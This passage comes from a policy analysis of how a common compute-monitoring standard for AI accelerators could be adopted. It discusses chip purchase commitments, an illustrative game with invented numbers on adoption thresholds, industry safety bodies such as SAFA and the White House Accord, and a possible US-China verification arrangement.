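| Nvidia GPUs | SpaceXAI, Microsoft, Nscale, Lambda | 251 | 31% |
| Trainium and other Amazon capacity | Amazon | At least 110 | 14% |
| AMD Instinct | AMD | More than 20 | 2% |

The shares are rough because the amounts span 2026 to 2036 and mix minimums, maximums and estimates. They still show why Anthropic, which has four types of accelerator to audit, would benefit from one set of monitoring tools.

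Anthropic has less power to demand a standard than its total spending commitments suggest. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026), roughly 80% of its obligations are ones that Anthropic can't cancel or must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Its commitment to Google runs to 2033 and its commitment to Amazon to 2036. Anthropic can leave the SpaceXAI contract more easily, on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027, but that would hurt SpaceXAI more than Nvidia, because SpaceXAI has already bought the GPUs.

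Anthropic's best opportunity to get the standard adopted is in its future purchases. It expects to spend $125 billion to $150 billion on TPU capacity for delivery between 2028 and 2031, and its payments depend partly on deployment conditions. If those terms are still open, Anthropic could ask that they include standard monitoring reports.

The shortage of AI computing makes it harder to get the standard adopted. Anthropic says its customers want more computing than it can supply, so it is unlikely to turn down chips because they lack a certified counter. SemiAnalysis judged that Amazon's Trainium2 lagged Nvidia's systems in many ways, yet the chip was pivotal to Amazon's deal with Anthropic. Buyers would likewise weigh a monitoring feature against price and delivery dates.

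Google's position is the most complicated because it designs the TPU, trains its own models on it, and rents it to Anthropic, in which it holds a stake. A standard would let outsiders examine hardware that Google now checks itself. But an independent certificate could help Google sell TPUs to customers who don't want to rely on a competitor's assurances.

OpenAI buys chips from several makers and also designs its own. In October 2025 it agreed to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs, and AMD gave it the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares if the two companies met certain targets. OpenAI therefore has a financial reason to favour common interfaces that help AMD win customers. But it would also have to pay to certify Jalapeño, the accelerator it designed, and would spread that cost over fewer chips than Nvidia could.

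### An invented adoption game

Suppose ten developers buy the same number of accelerators each year (all the numbers here are invented). Building, certifying and maintaining a monitoring feature costs chipmakers $800 million a year, which they recover equally from the developers that require the feature. Each of those developers gains $150 million a year because regulators and customers accept its reports without asking for separate audits.

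A developer that required the feature alone would pay the full $800 million for a $150 million benefit, losing $650 million. With five developers, each pays $160 million and still loses $10 million. Requiring the feature becomes worthwhile at six developers, when each pays about $133 million and gains $17 million. Once six have joined, the others will want to join too, and with all ten each gains $70 million. But nobody wants to be first, so it can happen that no developer requires the feature even though all of them would prefer that all ten did.

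A purchasing pact leaves the threshold at six developers but makes it easier to reach, because if five commit, only one more has to join. The pact could be written to take effect only when a sixth developer signs, so nobody would lose money if too few joined. The members would need legal advice, because rivals that jointly refuse to buy from a supplier can face an antitrust claim.

A law could require some developers to join. If it covered three of the ten, three more would still have to volunteer. The first volunteer would lose $50 million if no others joined, so the three might need a pact of their own. If developers without the feature were instead fined $60 million a year, the threshold would fall to four, because each member of a group of four would lose $50 million, less than the fine.

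If certified chips got export licences faster and this earned chipmakers an extra $400 million a year, the chipmakers would have only $400 million left to recover, and the threshold would fall to three.

| Change | Threshold | Volunteers still needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 |
| Pact of five developers | 6 | 1 |
| Law covering three developers | 6 | 3 |
| Fine of $60 million a year | 4 | 4 |
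| Easier export licences | 3 | 3 |
| Easier licences and a law covering three | 3 | 0 |

The result depends heavily on Nvidia. Suppose it refuses to take part, the other makers' costs stay the same, and each developer that requires the feature must spend an extra $100 million on substitutes. The gain per developer then falls to $50 million and the threshold rises to 16, which is more than the number of developers. Making export licences easier to get would lower the threshold to eight. A government that wanted a standard would do well to use these licences, since they are among the few things Nvidia needs that its customers can't offer.

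Real developers differ in size, so two or three large ones could reach the threshold without the others. The cost also looks small relative to their budgets. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and at that rate $80 million would be less than half a percent of a year's spending. For buyers of that size, the risk of losing access to chips is probably a bigger deterrent than the price of certification.

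### The bodies that could take up hardware

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) first reported. SAFA is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The companies hoped to launch it at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a similar body in July.

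According to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting incidents, work out how developers should carry out their voluntary promises, and certify auditors. Its founders had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself, or how it would divide that work with the US government's AI testing centre. The reports describe no work on hardware. Such work would fit most naturally into auditor certification, because SAFA could require auditors to know how to check attestations and compute logs.

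SAFA would lack the legal backing that gives FINRA its power. Federal law requires brokers that deal with the public to join a self-regulatory association, and a government agency supervises FINRA. SAFA's founders also wanted federal oversight at first, but the plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. The founders now intend to go ahead without it, and Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that they have not defined SAFA's enforcement powers.

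The White House Accord on Super Intelligence includes more of the companies that matter for hardware. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. They promised four layers of control: monitoring of their models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The National Law Review points out that the one-page document is voluntary and doesn't define who counts as an independent auditor or what the auditor must test.

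The companies met officials on 3 December and agreed on dates for the following commitments, none of which mentions accelerators. Reuters reports that by 31 December 2026 they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they aim for the board committee to have met.

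Google and Nvidia designed 87% of the capacity that the five largest designers shipped in late 2025, so an addition to the Accord could cover most new accelerators. The controls already agreed may lead to such an addition, because they should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", and a company can't confirm this without knowing which chips its models run on. The auditors could begin by asking for a list of chips and a log of jobs.

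| Venue | Who takes part | What it covers | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFA (planned) | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | Model testing, incident reports, auditors | None reported |
| White House Accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Internal controls and outside audits | None |
| Paris call for AI safety and security | Six governments and ten companies | Model testing, early warnings, common technical standards | None reported |
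| Open Compute Project | Cloud companies and their suppliers | Racks, links, management, firmware reviews | Yes, but not the counting of operations |
| Optical link agreement | Chipmakers and large buyers | Fibre connections | Yes, but no monitoring |

The Paris call of November 2026 has a broader membership than SAFA. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere among the companies that promised to develop and follow common technical standards. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta have not signed. The bodies that discuss outside checks and the bodies that design equipment still have separate agendas, though several companies belong to both kinds.

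### Whether these bodies entrench large companies

AI Central argues that the Accord is valuable to its signatories mainly because one line suggests that governments might later turn its steps into law. The signatories already have safety teams and board committees, while makers of open models and smaller developers would have to build them from nothing under rules their largest competitors wrote. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). SAFA's critics are also concerned about barriers to entry.

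Supporters can reply that duties don't have to be the same for everyone. The Frontier Act, a bill two House members introduced in 2026, sorts developers into tiers by size. All of them would report serious incidents, but only the very largest would have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department, as Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* explains. Monitoring hardware could burden small developers even less. If the chipmaker builds in the counter and the cloud company handles the reports, a start-up that rents 500 GPUs has almost nothing to do.

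That reply answers the complaint about cost better than the complaint about who writes the rules. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to large companies deciding them alone. Cohere later signed the Paris call alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests he was sincere.

Small chipmakers have more reason to object to the cost. If designing and certifying a counter cost $20 million, a company that sells a million accelerators would add $20 to the cost of each, while a newcomer that sells 10,000 would add $2,000. A free, shared design for the counter would cut most of this cost, as Caliptra does for the root of trust. The standards body could also give small chipmakers and auditors votes and open its drafts to the public.

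### What an agreement covering Huawei would require

A standard that left out Huawei would still cover 97% of the capacity that the five largest designers shipped in late 2025. That would be enough for an American or European regulator, but useless for an agreement in which the United States and China each limited their AI development, because China increasingly depends on Huawei's chips.

The Chinese government could probably get its companies to adopt a standard faster than the American government could. China already combines mandatory registration and testing of models with technical standards, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank. A government that can order every buyer to join doesn't have to worry about reaching the threshold in the adoption game.

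Disclosure would be harder for Beijing to accept. A full register of Chinese accelerators would show the American government how well its export controls were working and where the shortages were. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a leading model and that Huawei could offer 16,000, according to Transformer. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of them that year for all its customers. The register would also have to include any smuggled Nvidia chips. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has claimed that the Chinese developer Moonshot trained its Kimi model on restricted Nvidia chips. China is unlikely to declare such chips unless the United States promises not to use the register to punish their owners.

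The table lists probable objections to the main terms of an agreement. These are judgements, since neither government has published a position on a shared hardware standard.

| Possible term | Likely American objection | Likely Chinese objection |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides register every accelerator | Exposes government and military clusters | Exposes Huawei's output and smuggled chips |
| Every chip contains the same security circuit | Gives China restricted chip technology | The circuit could hide a back door |
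| Chips report to a shared server | China could learn how American developers use their chips | The United States could use the reports to enforce export controls |
| Foreign inspectors visit data centres | They could steal model weights | They could map China's computing capacity |
| China gets more American chips in return | Weakens export controls | Few, though it might not trust the supply to last |

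Some parts of the standard look more negotiable. Both sides could share the report format and the tests, build their own counters, and rely on power meters and a jointly inspected outside device for the rest. This would provide weaker evidence than a fully shared system could, but each side could check it.

The two governments could begin with a trial that imposes no limits on either side. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment as a precedent. American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site with their own instruments. They were trying to settle how to verify a 150-kiloton limit on underground tests. The two countries had agreed to the limit in 1974 but ratified it only in 1990, after negotiating new verification rules.

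A version for accelerators would cost very little. American engineers would run calculations of known size on Huawei's Ascend chips, Chinese engineers would do the same on Nvidia's, and both groups would compare the chips' counts with readings from their own power meters. The engineers would need permission first. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using certain Ascend chips could break American export rules.
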